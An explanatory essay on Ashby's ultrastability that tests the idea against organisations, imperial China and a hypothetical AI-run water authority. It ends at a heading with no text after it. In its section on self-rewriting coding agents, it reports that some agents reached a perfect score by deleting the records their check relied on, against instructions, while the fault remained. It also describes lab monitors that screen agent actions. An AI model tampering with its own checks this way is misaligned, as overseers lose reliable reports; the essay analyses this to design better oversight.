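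In *Life After Ashby*, Froese and Stewart (2010) blame Ashby's way of thinking for problems in Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's later theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. The theory defines a living thing as one whose processes continually make the parts that carry out those same processes. Froese and Stewart hold that this definition fails to account for norms, among other things, and trace the failure to the abstract systems framework in which it was formulated, of which they consider Ashby's cybernetics the prime example. They would restrict autopoiesis to chemical self-production in systems kept far from equilibrium.

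Ashby defines survival abstractly, as the stability of a set of states. In a passage from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that the discussion-group post *Cf* reproduces, a living mouse can be in any of the states M₁ to M_k. A cat then acts on the mouse, and the mouse has survived if the resulting state is still one of M₁ to M_k. The definition is exact, but it would work equally well for any other set, so the norm comes from whoever picks the set. If M₁ to M_k were the states in which the mouse is in the left half of its cage, the mathematics would be unchanged, and "survival" would mean staying on the left.

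Ashby at least partly answered this question in his notes of 1957. He defined a machine's essential variables as those whose change would alter the rule by which it passes from one state to the next, in effect turning it into a different machine. Whether a variable is essential is then a fact about the machine, not an observer's choice. By this test the homeostat's electricity supply is essential, yet the homeostat does nothing to protect it, while the 45-degree limit is merely where Ashby put the relay. In a cat, a variable that triggers a change in behaviour can also be essential by this test. A rise in body temperature makes the cat behave differently, and a large enough rise would turn it into a different machine.

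*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* defends Ashby more directly. It argues that essential variables already provide the inner purpose that critics ask for, because a system reorganises when one of them crosses a threshold inside the system, whatever is happening outside. This is a weaker sense of "internal" than the critics use, since the homeostat's threshold is inside the machine but did not originate there. The paper also says that its definition of norms is compatible with several accounts of where norms come from, so it does not settle that dispute.

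A more modest defence is that Ashby was working on a different question. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013), another reply to Franchi's article, says that the homeostat was a study of adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it. If so, Ashby's work neither conflicts with modern theories of autonomy nor directly supports them. This seems right, and others can still borrow from him. Barandiaran, a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, for example, makes the maintenance of essential variables part of his definition of autonomous behaviour.

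Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, reject Froese and Stewart's history but see a deep difference between the two theories. Ashby describes fixed components that pass through a given range of states. They cite the historian Andrew Pickering, who thought a main limit of this early cybernetics was that such a system can only select from possibilities it already has. A living system makes its own components and, on their account, continually regenerates the conditions under which it can live. The pattern of relations between its processes stays the same, while its structure can vary within limits.

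If they are right, even the list of essential variables can change within one life. A tadpole dies if its gills dry out, and the frog it becomes has no gills. A defender of Ashby could reply that heredity also determines this change, as it does the response to a hormone, so the animal chose neither list.

That reply points to a weakness in the original complaint. Cats did not choose their limits either. Natural selection set them before any particular cat was born, so having limits set from outside does not distinguish a cat from a homeostat. A better distinction is what happens when the limits are wrong. Cats with bad limits die, which is how cats came to have limits that suit them. In a homeostat with a bad limit, a magnet rests against its stop until somebody alters the relay. Nothing in the machine would resist the alteration. If Ashby had rebuilt the relay to close at 20 degrees, the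 homeostat would have searched for settings that kept its magnets within 20 degrees, just as it had for 45.

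## Have organisations and states ever worked this way?

Ashby knew where the homeostat's limits lay because he had built the relay himself. Anyone who calls a company or an empire ultrastable has to find the limits in the historical record. That is dangerously easy, because anything that has lasted a long time must have kept something steady. Three tests make the claim harder to meet:

1. *Naming.* Someone can state the essential variables and their limits before the crisis comes.
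2. *Threshold.* When a variable reaches its limit, the rules themselves change. Greater effort under the old rules doesn't count.
3. *Retention.* Rules that end the crisis stay in force, and rules that fail to end it give way to others.

The Tsembaga, a small farming people of New Guinea, show why the threshold test requires a change of rules. *The Cybernetics of Stability and Regulation in Social Systems* (Ben-Eli, 1976) uses them as its example, drawing on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's fieldwork. By Rappaport's account, the Tsembaga let their pigs multiply until feeding them became a burden, then held a festival and slaughtered much of the herd. The size of the herd is a named quantity with something like a limit. But the festival is one of the rules, and the same rules govern the next cycle, so this is a first loop, much like a thermostat. A second loop would replace the custom of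 holding festivals if the custom stopped working.

### Cadwallader and Beer

The American sociologist Mervyn Cadwallader brought ultrastability into the study of organisations in 1959, in a short article on how complex organisations change. He argued that an organisation in a changing environment can last only by altering its own structure, and he called this capacity ultrastability, after Ashby. This was his reply to critics who said that theories of social equilibrium could not account for change. He explained why some organisations innovate faster than others in terms of information, such as how much variety an organisation takes in, how much it remembers and what rules govern its attempts to solve problems.

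This keeps the idea of surviving through a change of structure but leaves out the trigger, so a company that reorganised every year simply because its director wanted to could qualify. Later sociologists went further in the same direction. *Radical Dimensions of Modern Systems Theory* describes ultrastable societies as those that routinely generate new forms, and contrasts them with repressive societies closed to variety, where people who cannot leave build underground structures to bring about change. The contrast is useful, but Ashby's ultrastable machine does not seek variety once it has a setting that works.

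Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics, kept closer to the original in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). He wanted to persuade managers that a system can cope with dangers nobody has listed, so he imagined a computer in a burning building. It has no thermometer, but its internal check calculations stop coming out right, so it starts its driving wheels and leaves. According to Beer, such a system needs only a measure of its own departure from stability and rules for experimenting with responses. The example conveys the idea well but leaves out the search, in which the computer might have tried many other responses before starting its wheels.

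Beer's mathematics describes something else. Suppose the forward part of a system multiplies its input by f, and a feedback path subtracts a fraction F of the output from the input. The ratio of output to input is then

f / (1 + fF)

If f is 100 and F is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.96. If f doubles to 200, the ratio rises only to about 1.98, so a large change inside the system barely affects its output. This is what a good first loop does, though Beer presented it as a step towards understanding ultrastability. If someone reverses the feedback connection, errors reinforce themselves, and the formula includes no way to replace F. His glossary likewise defines ultrastability as returning to equilibrium after an unanalysed disturbance, without mentioning a change of parameters.

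Beer's practical designs did include a trigger. He called a signal "algedonic" if, like pain or pleasure, it carries no explanation, and gave the example of a fail-safe device that shuts down a whole plant when a critical variable passes its limit. From 1971 to 1973 he applied his approach to Chile's nationalised industries in Project Cybersyn, for Salvador Allende's government. Factories sent in production figures, and a computer program compared them with their expected ranges. If a factory did not fix a fault within an agreed time, a warning went to the level above.

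Cybersyn passes the naming test because its designers chose the indicators and ranges beforehand. It partly passes the threshold test, since crossing a limit brought in a more senior manager but did not itself change the rules. There was little time to see what it would retain, because a military coup overthrew the government in September 1973. The indicators measured production, so they did not track the threat from the army. In the book's second edition, Beer wrote that he knew of no government that had redesigned its administration on cybernetic principles.

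Beer also thought that new governments enjoy a honeymoon because the administration does not at first know how to react to an unfamiliar policy. Once officials understand the policy, they can go back to obstructing. If he was right, governments will often fail the retention test, because officials can learn to block a reform whether or not it was ending the crisis.

### Changing the language of a company

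Geoghegan and Pangaro drew on their experience at Du Pont and Sun Microsystems to ask why mature corporations so often stop finding good investments and begin cutting staff. They argued that people in a company act by reaching agreements, and can only agree on what they have the shared language to discuss.

They distinguish two kinds of error. Holding too much stock is a first-order error, which a company can correct because its managers already have words for inventory and targets for it. A second-order error occurs when the company is doing the wrong things and its managers lack the language to say so. Their example is a firm that thinks of productivity as making each unit of work cheaper. Wealth in its economy increasingly comes from making it cheaper to reduce uncertainty, but the firm's business plan has no terms for describing this.

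The remedy is to protect people who introduce new language. Geoghegan and Pangaro describe three classes of change (invention, discovery and efficiency) and hold that different sorts of people carry out each. In the 1960s Carver Mead asked how many switches could in theory fit on a silicon chip, which opened a new field. Others worked out how to approach that limit, and still others improved the methods year by year. Geoghegan and Pangaro argue that the sequence runs only one way, so a company that keeps only its efficiency experts will not get back to invention.

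By Ashby's arithmetic, the quickest search changes all the parts at once and then redraws only those that failed. But the arithmetic leaves out the attention and communication that changes demand from the people involved. Geoghegan and Pangaro think simultaneous changes demand too much of both, so they recommend changing one part at a time. This is sensible advice for an office, where people have to coordinate with each other.

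The proposal fits Ashby's design less well than its authors claim. They treat a company's "shared truths" as its essential variables. A truth has no upper and lower limit, so it is hard to say when the second loop should start. More awkwardly, if the shared truths exist in the language and the remedy is to change the language, the remedy changes the essential variables. Their list for individual employees, which includes status and making a living, comes closer to what Ashby meant.

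The design also fails the threshold test, because it calls for new language continually, whether or not a limit has been crossed. For retention, Geoghegan and Pangaro cite the "elimination of the unfit", but a company that goes bankrupt does not retain anything. Elimination selects among companies, as natural selection does among cats, and does not show that any one company has a second loop. They offered their case as a legal brief for others to criticise, which is fair, since they did not compare companies that followed the design with companies that did not.

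### The empire that came back

In the 1980s Jin Guantao and his wife Liu Qingfeng argued that China had been an ultrastable system for some two thousand years. Cybernetics already had a following there. By the mid-1950s, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen was proposing quantitative methods for studying the country's economy and society. According to a summary of Jin and Liu's 1984 book, reproduced by the blogger kellychang2713 (2025), imperial China had three subsystems, the peasant economy, the bureaucracy and Confucian thought, which were so tightly connected that none could stray far from its normal working. A sequel in 1993 carried the argument to 1956.

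In *An Ultrastable System*, Jin asks how China held together when farming societies are usually too poor and scattered for anyone to govern over great distances. Under the Qing, the last dynasty, the imperial bureaucracy had only some 20,000 officials and reached down only to the county, where about five of them governed 250,000 people. Below them, the gentry collected taxes and raised soldiers. They numbered about 1.4 million, and many were retired officials. Lineages (large groups of related families) kept order in the villages.

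Jin argues that a common belief in Confucian ethics held together three layers whose separate interests might have divided them. Every ambitious man studied the same doctrine to pass the examinations for office. The doctrine treated the family and the state as versions of one structure, so loyalty learned at home extended to the state. Jin calls this combination of moral ideology and social organisation an "integrative structure".

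Dynasties fell because powerful families took over land and officials grew corrupt. But people judged the failing government by Confucian standards, and its failure discredited the rulers but not the standards. After each collapse, educated men still agreed on what a proper government looked like and could build another one. In Jin and Liu's view, the rise and fall of dynasties therefore helped keep the larger system stable.

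The most interesting evidence comes from when the structure failed to return. Jin argues that the structure resisted modernisation because most of the wealth lay in the countryside, beyond the government's reach. In the late nineteenth century the Qing government's revenue was about 2.4 per cent of national product. After 1901 the government began serious reforms, abolishing the old examinations in 1905 and encouraging industry, and the gentry moved to the cities to take part. That removed the middle layer from the villages, and the whole structure collapsed within a decade. This supports Jin's claim that the layers depended on each other, though foreign invasion and debt were damaging the empire at the same time.

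### Ashby's mechanism or its reverse?

On Jin's account, the old dynastic cycle is close to the reverse of what Ashby built.

| | The homeostat | The dynastic cycle |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The limits on the magnets | The bond between Confucian belief and the three layers |
| What a crisis removes | The current setting | The ruling house and its officials |
| Where the replacement comes from | The next position of a switch | A pattern that educated men still share |

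The bond between belief and organisation determines how the society behaves, so in Ashby's vocabulary it is a parameter. The homeostat survives because its parameters change, whereas Jin's China survives because this one stays fixed. Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) attributes the homeostat's reorganisation purely to randomisation at its upper level. The homeostat had no old pattern to return to. An empire that returns to its former shape after a violent disturbance has ordinary stability, but can recover from an unusually wide range of states.

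A defender could answer that a blind search may also end in the same place every time. Suppose only one arrangement in ten can hold a large farming society together. After every collapse, a blind search would eventually reach that arrangement, and an observer who saw only the results would think the society had remembered it. The failed attempts would reveal the search, because it would need ten attempts on average. The Qing, however, took over much of the Ming government they replaced after 1644, which looks like restoration. A blind search is more plausible for the centuries of division after the Han dynasty fell in 220.

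The years from 1901 to 1949 fit Ashby's model better. The reformed monarchy fell in 1911. A republic with more than three hundred political parties gave way to warlords, and Guangdong's tax revenue fell from 38 million yuan in 1912 to 9.7 million in 1924. The Nationalist Party reunited much of the country in 1927, but its members were concentrated in the cities. Jin reports one member for every 200 people in Shanghai and one for every 5,000 in rural districts such as Shandong's. The Communists trained peasants as officials and reached every village. State revenue from agriculture rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national output to about 20 per cent after 1949.

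Here several arrangements failed in turn and one lasted, which roughly meets the retention test. Jin thinks the deep structure survived even this, since one moral ideology again held officials and villages together. He compares it to turning an opera mask upside down and still seeing a face. But if replacing Confucius with Marx and landlords with party officials counts as keeping the structure, it is hard to imagine what would count as changing it.

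Neither period passes the naming test. Jin and Liu identified what had stayed constant by looking back over two thousand years, and they did not specify a level of land seizure or corruption at which a dynasty must fall. Jin did predict that the structure built after 1949 would collapse without political reform. That structure is still in place a quarter of a century after the essay's 2001 publication in English. This doesn't refute him, because he gave no date, but without a date or a threshold his prediction is hard to test.

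### What historians dispute

Most of Jin's figures for the traditional order describe the Qing, so they cannot show that the same structure existed two thousand years earlier. The Qin dynasty, which first unified the empire in 221 BC, followed Legalism, a doctrine of strict law and central power, and suppressed Confucian books. Han emperors chose most officials by recommendation, and the examinations began only around 600. Confucian belief and recruitment by examination therefore cannot explain the first unification, although Jin traces it to scholars united by Confucianism.

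Other scholars give belief a smaller role throughout. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao describes pre-modern China as a Confucian-Legalist state. Qin, in *Qin Hui on the cyclicality of Chinese history*, stresses that Legalist writers taught rulers to be suspicious and to balance rivals against each other. He suggests that children's primers often reveal people's real outlook better than the Confucian classics do. If officials recited the classics but acted on the primers, common belief did less to hold China together than Jin supposes. The historian Liu Zehua goes further, arguing that the power of the king, later the emperor, shaped the whole society.

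The cycle also has other explanations. In *System Efficiency, System Rigidity and Cyclical Rise and Fall of Dynasties*, Yang, Jin and Jiang (2016) use institutional economics to explain it by how efficient and rigid a dynasty's institutions were. This could explain the decline without any common ideology, but the resemblance between one dynasty and the next would still need explaining.

In *Society of Imperial Power*, Feng (2015) objects to calling China from the Qin to the Qing "feudal", as the title of the 1984 book does. He argues that centrally governed prefectures and counties were the main basis of power, and that fiefs were secondary. This is a stronger objection to the word "feudal" than to the mechanism, which relies on a central bureaucracy. A broader objection is essentialism, which means explaining a country's history by a permanent national character. Geremie Barmé recalls in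 China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* that social scientists dismissed similar arguments on this ground in 1992. The objection has some force against a "deep structure" that no event could disprove, but less against the specific claim that gentry, lineages and officials depended on one another.

### What the analogy loses

China failed repeatedly if its essential variable is political unity, but never came close to failing if it is the survival of the written language. The same problem arises with other states, because a historian who chooses the variable afterwards can make any surviving state look ultrastable. The system's boundary is also uncertain. The fall of the Ming was a death if the system is the dynasty, but a change of setting if it is the civilisation. *feedback cybernetics and sociology* lists the difficulty of saying where a social group begins and ends among the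 problems of applying cybernetics to society. These doubts arise before the question of which of the four senses of "fixed" is meant.

People also disagree about limits. Suppose one party regards unemployment of 5 per cent as a crisis and another will tolerate 10. At 7 per cent, the first will demand new rules while the second defends the old ones. Which limit counts then depends on who has power. Nechansky (2008), in *The cybernetics of social change*, argues that a society endangers its long-term stability when its leaders neither represent nor pursue the interests of some part of it. In terms of the two loops, such a group can be far past its own limit without being detected by the sensors that trigger a change of rules.

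Unlike a bad stepping-switch position in Ashby's homeostat, a failed trial by a state or organisation can kill people. It also leaves behind grievances, debts and armed men, so the next trial starts in worse conditions.

Reformers don't choose at random, but this matters less than it first appears, because a second loop does not need random trials. Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as following routines that come from their history and change step by step in response to results. The last Qing reformers had Japan's example before them, and thousands of young Chinese went there to study. Reformers may also foresee less than they think. *Camping on Seesaws*, an essay on organisations that redesign themselves, argues that abrupt interventions set off reactions nobody can reliably predict. If so, a reformer's reasons for choosing a change may have little to do with whether it works.

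Deliberate choice can even narrow the search. For three decades before 1895, Qing officials tried to adopt Western technology while keeping Confucian institutions intact. They bought arsenals and built factories, but Jin argues that they had already ruled out the changes modernisation required. A random search would have left those changes possible.

### Selection without a plan

The best defence of the analogy is that selection by survival needs no common intention. The homeostat got rid of its bad settings although none of its parts had stability as a goal. In the same way, selection can act on a country whose factions dispute its goals, its limits and even what has gone wrong, and whose reformers are muddled. Between 1912 and 1922 China had more than 179 mutinies, mainly because soldiers had not received their pay. The soldiers were not trying to test a constitution, but a government that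 cannot pay its army is unlikely to last, whatever anyone thinks of its principles.

The choice of essential variable determines what the selection protects. Arrangements last if they keep a government in office, whether or not they keep people fed. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961. The Communist Party eventually withdrew the policies that had caused it, but the form of government stayed. Judged by whether people had food, the second loop started far too late. When that loop responds only to threats to the government, people can starve for a long time before any rule changes.

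## How would a double loop work in an order run by AI?

The Chinese empire failed the naming test because nobody had written down its essential variables and their limits before a crisis came. The founders of an AI-run order could write them down in advance and connect the limits directly to whatever replaces the rules. A shortage of food or water would then trigger a change of institutions even if the government itself was in no danger.

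AI administrators would operate the first loop, adjusting prices, repairs and deliveries from day to day within the current rules. When an essential variable reached its trigger limit, other AI systems would replace the rules, the agencies that apply them or the AI administrators themselves. This arrangement is extrapolated from Ashby's design, and nobody seems to have proposed it for a whole society. The nearest proposal, by Wang and colleagues, concerns single AI agents. Its fast loop repeatedly restates the original task to the agent, and its slow loop revises the goal, or refers the decision to a person, if the agent keeps straying. The agent would also test a revised goal in a model of its surroundings before adopting it, which would suit a society as well.

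| Ashby's design | In an AI-run order | In a city's water supply |
|---|---|---|
| Essential variable | A quantity people need to keep within limits | The stock in the reservoirs |
| Sensor | Instruments and the offices that read them | Reservoir gauges |
| First loop | AI administrators working within the rules | Opening valves, sending out repair crews |
| Setting | The rules, agencies and AI models in force | Tariffs, rationing law, the water agency |
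| Second loop | Other AI systems that replace the setting at the trigger limit | A new tariff, a new agency or a new model |

The administrators could do their work perfectly and still fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why with Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A heating system, for example, has to be powerful enough for extreme weather as well as mild. Suppose a drought halves the water flowing into a city, and the strictest rationing the law allows cuts consumption by only a fifth. No administrator could keep the water stock steady within the law, so the second loop would have to change what the administrators are allowed to do.

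New rules would not help if the administering model itself were faulty, for example if it misread the meters. The second loop therefore has to be able to replace the model as well as the rules. It should also run on a different model, since a fault common to both loops could go uncorrected.

As in Ashby's machine, the second loop must not change its own limits. Otherwise, the water authority could end an alarm by changing the limits instead of finding water. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) contrasts Ashby's design with controllers that also adjust their own targets, which are often useful because a sensible target may depend on the season. Who chooses the limits matters even more if the limits last, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* warns that very stable institutions could carry out badly chosen values.

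### Five trials

Suppose a city measures its water in days' supply, meaning how long the reservoirs would last at normal use with no inflow. The trigger limit is 60 days and the survival limit is 20. Under a failing rule the stock falls by 2 days' supply a week, and the city needs 4 weeks to judge a new rule, so each failed trial lowers the stock by 8 days' supply. The city therefore has five trials before the stock falls from 60 days to 20.

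If ten of the hundred rules it could try would stop the fall, a blind search picks a working rule one time in ten. By the formula for surviving one crisis, the city's chance of survival is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If it could raise the chance per trial to one in two, its chance of survival would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent.

A fairly ordinary simulator could make that difference. Suppose it misjudges one rule in ten, approving nine of the ten working rules and nine of the ninety that fail. Only half of the eighteen approved rules would work, but the simulator would still raise the city's chance of survival from 41 to 97 per cent. It would do this without using any water, because the failures it catches happen inside a computer.

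The real trials would still take about four weeks each. Computers can read the meters every minute, but households need time to notice a new tariff and change their habits, and nobody can control when it rains.

AI could also start the search sooner. If the stock is at 100 days' supply and is forecast to fall to 60, the city can begin 20 weeks early and fit in ten trials. With a blind search, this raises the city's chance of survival only to 65 per cent, well below its chance with a guided search begun at the ordinary trigger limit. With these numbers, knowing which rules to try helps more than knowing early that something is wrong. With both, the city would survive 99.9 per cent of the time.

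Ashby came to favour acting before an error occurs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow exposed to ice-cold air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold and its body responds before its blood cools, so its brain temperature rises without falling first. A centre in the brain also produces more heat when the blood cools, but it is only a reserve. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since some error must always get through before it can act. An ultrastable second loop regulates by error, so by 1970 Ashby was recommending a better method than his own machine's for cases where the cause of an error can be detected.

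Acting early exposes the city to a risk that the cow doesn't face. If the forecast is a false alarm, the city replaces a working rule with one that has an even chance of failing. The cow's extra heat fades within the hour, but a city that has abolished its water agency may struggle to restore it.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that any regulator that is both successful and simple must model the system it regulates. If they were right, an AI-run order that regulated well would have to contain a model of its society, even if no one had set out to build one.

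Their theorem concerns a regulator and the system it regulates, which jointly produce an outcome. They measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and grows as the outcomes become more scattered. The best regulator is one that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose half the months in a city are dry and half are wet, and each month a regulator either stores water or releases it. Storing in a dry month or releasing in a wet one keeps the reservoir steady. Releasing in a dry month empties it, and storing in a wet month makes it overflow. If the regulator always stores, the reservoir is steady half the time and overflows the other half, so the outcome has an entropy of one bit. If it stores in dry months and releases in wet ones, the reservoir is steady every month and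 the entropy is zero.

By the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always works like this one, with a single response for each state of the system. Suppose one of the best regulators sometimes gave different responses to the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes less scattered and so lower their entropy. This is impossible, because the regulator was already among the best. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so removing all but one leaves the outcomes unchanged. Conant and Ashby call the resulting mapping from states to responses a model.

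This is much less than most people mean by a model. The regulator in the example has a two-line table and can't predict whether next month will be wet. If one response suited every state, a regulator that always gave that response would count as a model. The measure of success is also odd, because a reservoir that is always empty has zero entropy, the best possible score. Conant and Ashby themselves note that needlessly complicated regulators can do equally well without being models, and that the theorem holds only while the system's statistics stay roughly constant, so a changing system needs a changing model. Critics have complained that the proof doesn't support the paper's title, and they seem right if "model" means something that can predict.

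Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that does concern prediction. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it goes for. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal the probabilities implicit in its behaviour. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then its behaviour determines an estimate of P that is wrong by at most

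√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an event that happens half the time is within about 0.11 of its true probability. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened and still meet the standard. This is worrying for a second loop because it deals mostly with rare events.

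The result also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and whose laws never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The assumption of unchanging laws is a bigger obstacle here, since a society that keeps replacing its institutions keeps changing how people respond to its administrators. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate results. An administrator that merely reacts to today's readings may therefore have no model of the city. That would be tolerable in the first loop, but the second would have to search without being able to predict the effects of its changes.

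### When the model is wrong

Every simulator leaves things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, but in a crisis people may find that they misjudged which properties were relevant. Suppose the city's simulator assumes that farms pump only what they report, when unreported wells are the main cause of the loss. It will approve rules that raise household tariffs and reject rules that put meters on wells. If all ten working rules concern wells, none of them will be on the approved list, and the guided search will fail however many trials it gets, while a blind search would still have a 41 per cent chance of success.

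The city can insure against this by keeping one of its five trials for a rule drawn at random from the full hundred.

| How the city uses its trials | Survival if the model is sound | Survival if it rejects every working rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five guided | 97% | 0% |
| Four guided, one blind | 94% | 10% |
| Five blind | 41% | 41% |

Using some of the five trials on options outside the approved list loses about 2.5 percentage points if the model is sound and gains 10 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad model is more than one in five. A city that thinks the chance is lower does better to use all five trials on the approved list.

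The trials also test the simulator. If the city starts out 90 per cent sure that its simulator is sound, three failures in a row should lower its confidence to about 53 per cent, because a sound simulator would fail three times in a row only one time in eight. By then the city should be looking for what the simulator has missed. A purely blind search provides no such test because it makes no predictions.

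A guided search still counts as ultrastability if the city judges each rule by its effect on the real reservoir. The definition doesn't depend on the order of the trials, so they can come from a very good economist or a table of random numbers. But if the city accepted a rule because the simulated reservoir recovered, and stopped reading the gauge, its second loop would be regulating the simulation.

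Acting early is harder to fit into Ashby's scheme, because in his later description the step-mechanisms change when, and only when, a variable passes its limits. One way round this is to treat the forecast as a sensor. If the stock is falling by 2 days' supply a week, the forecast for 20 weeks ahead is today's stock minus 40 days' supply. A second loop that reads this forecast and keeps its limit of 60 starts when the reservoirs hold 100 days' supply. The machine is then formally ultrastable again, but it depends on a forecast that can be badly wrong. The sensible arrangement, as in the cow, is to act mainly on the forecast and keep the gauge, still set at 60, as a backup.

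### A program that rewrites itself

Programmers have already built AI programs that change their own workings while a test stays fixed. The best-known example comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Because such proofs are practically impossible to find, *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a test.

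Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have had few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

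After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from changes to the agent, such as better editing tools and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. The evolved agent also outperformed the original when both used a newer model, scoring 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench against 19.0.

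Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the modifier never improved, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, there was no archive, and the system always modified its latest working version. This also did worse, because one poor change hampered everything after it. The second version is closer to the homeostat, which keeps only its current setting. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and an archive lets such agents lead to better ones later. A city can't keep eighty water laws in force at once to see which ones lead to better laws, though it could do so in a simulator.

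This is a kind of second loop, in which the code is the setting and an exam takes the place of the reservoir. The agents could not change the language model, the exam or the rules for choosing parents. In the water authority example, this would be like officials rewriting their procedures while their abilities stayed the same. But the system has no equivalent of a trigger limit. It modifies agents even when they are doing well, and would continue for as long as someone paid for the computing. One SWE-bench run lasted about two weeks. The system looks for the best score it can get, whereas Ashby's machine stops at the first adequate setting.

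The experiment most useful to anyone designing a society concerned a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out imaginary results from tools it had never run. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this, and scored each agent from 0 to 2 with a check that relied on records made by the agent's own code. One line of agents actually reduced the fault and reached 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing those records, which the instructions said to leave alone, and the fault remained. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents because they had found that such interference was more common when the agents could see it.

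In Ashby's terms, the search had changed the sensor and left the limits where they were. This required no intent to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever scores well will keep a broken gauge if breaking the gauge is possible and scores best. The same could happen in a water agency that maintains its own gauges. The gauges should therefore not be part of anything the second loop can replace. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar, an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it. This is only a partial solution, because the world can still change around a sensor that nobody may alter, as in the example of the food that people bought and threw away.

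Later systems let the search change more of their own machinery. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure for proposing improvements part of the code that the agent can rewrite. Their agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. After practising on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, they were also better at producing agents to grade mathematics, and nearly all of this benefit came from the improved procedure for making improvements. The language models and evaluation methods stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parent agents in the main experiments. The researchers say they have not shown self-improvement to be unlimited or self-accelerating.

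### AI systems revising AI systems in 2026

Outside such experiments, the companies that build advanced AI have gone furthest in using AI to revise AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published in September 2026. Anthropic rated its own research and development on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude did 26 per cent of the work at level 4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at level 5. Because Anthropic rated itself, using its internal messages and documents, the rise is more trustworthy than the exact share.

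OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. The company's research agents put in 3.1 working days for every working day of its human staff. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to release a model or pause work on it. So AI systems now do much of the work of changing AI systems, while people keep the job that the second loop would do in an order run by AI.

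People at OpenAI have operated something like a second loop around their own models. The company had defined in advance a "critical" level of ability in cyberattack. On 7 August 2026, early evidence suggested that its new model, Astra, might have reached that level, and OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. This does well on the naming and threshold tests, since OpenAI had named a limit and changed the rules when a model seemed to reach it. The following week is a warning, though, because the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. OpenAI treats this as researchers finding other uses for the machines. Water users would also look for alternatives, and households rationed by a city might soon drill many new wells.

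Supervision at this scale already relies heavily on machines. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, according to Mint, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, blocking about one in 47,000. A second system flagged some 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Nobody can tell from those 50 alone whether the monitors picked the right records, which is a reason to have sensors that the company doesn't control. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

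Where people do check the work themselves, they become the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits the company's output of code. The same delay would be dangerous in the city. Suppose people take four weeks to approve each new rule, and the old one stays in force meanwhile. Each trial then uses 16 days' supply instead of 8, so only two trials fit between the limits, and even the guided search succeeds just 75 per cent of the time. The city could get its five trials back if people approved a list of rules in a wet year, before anyone needed them. But they would be judging rules for a drought they had not yet seen, relying on the same simulator for guidance.

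## Could the essential variables stay fixed permanently?

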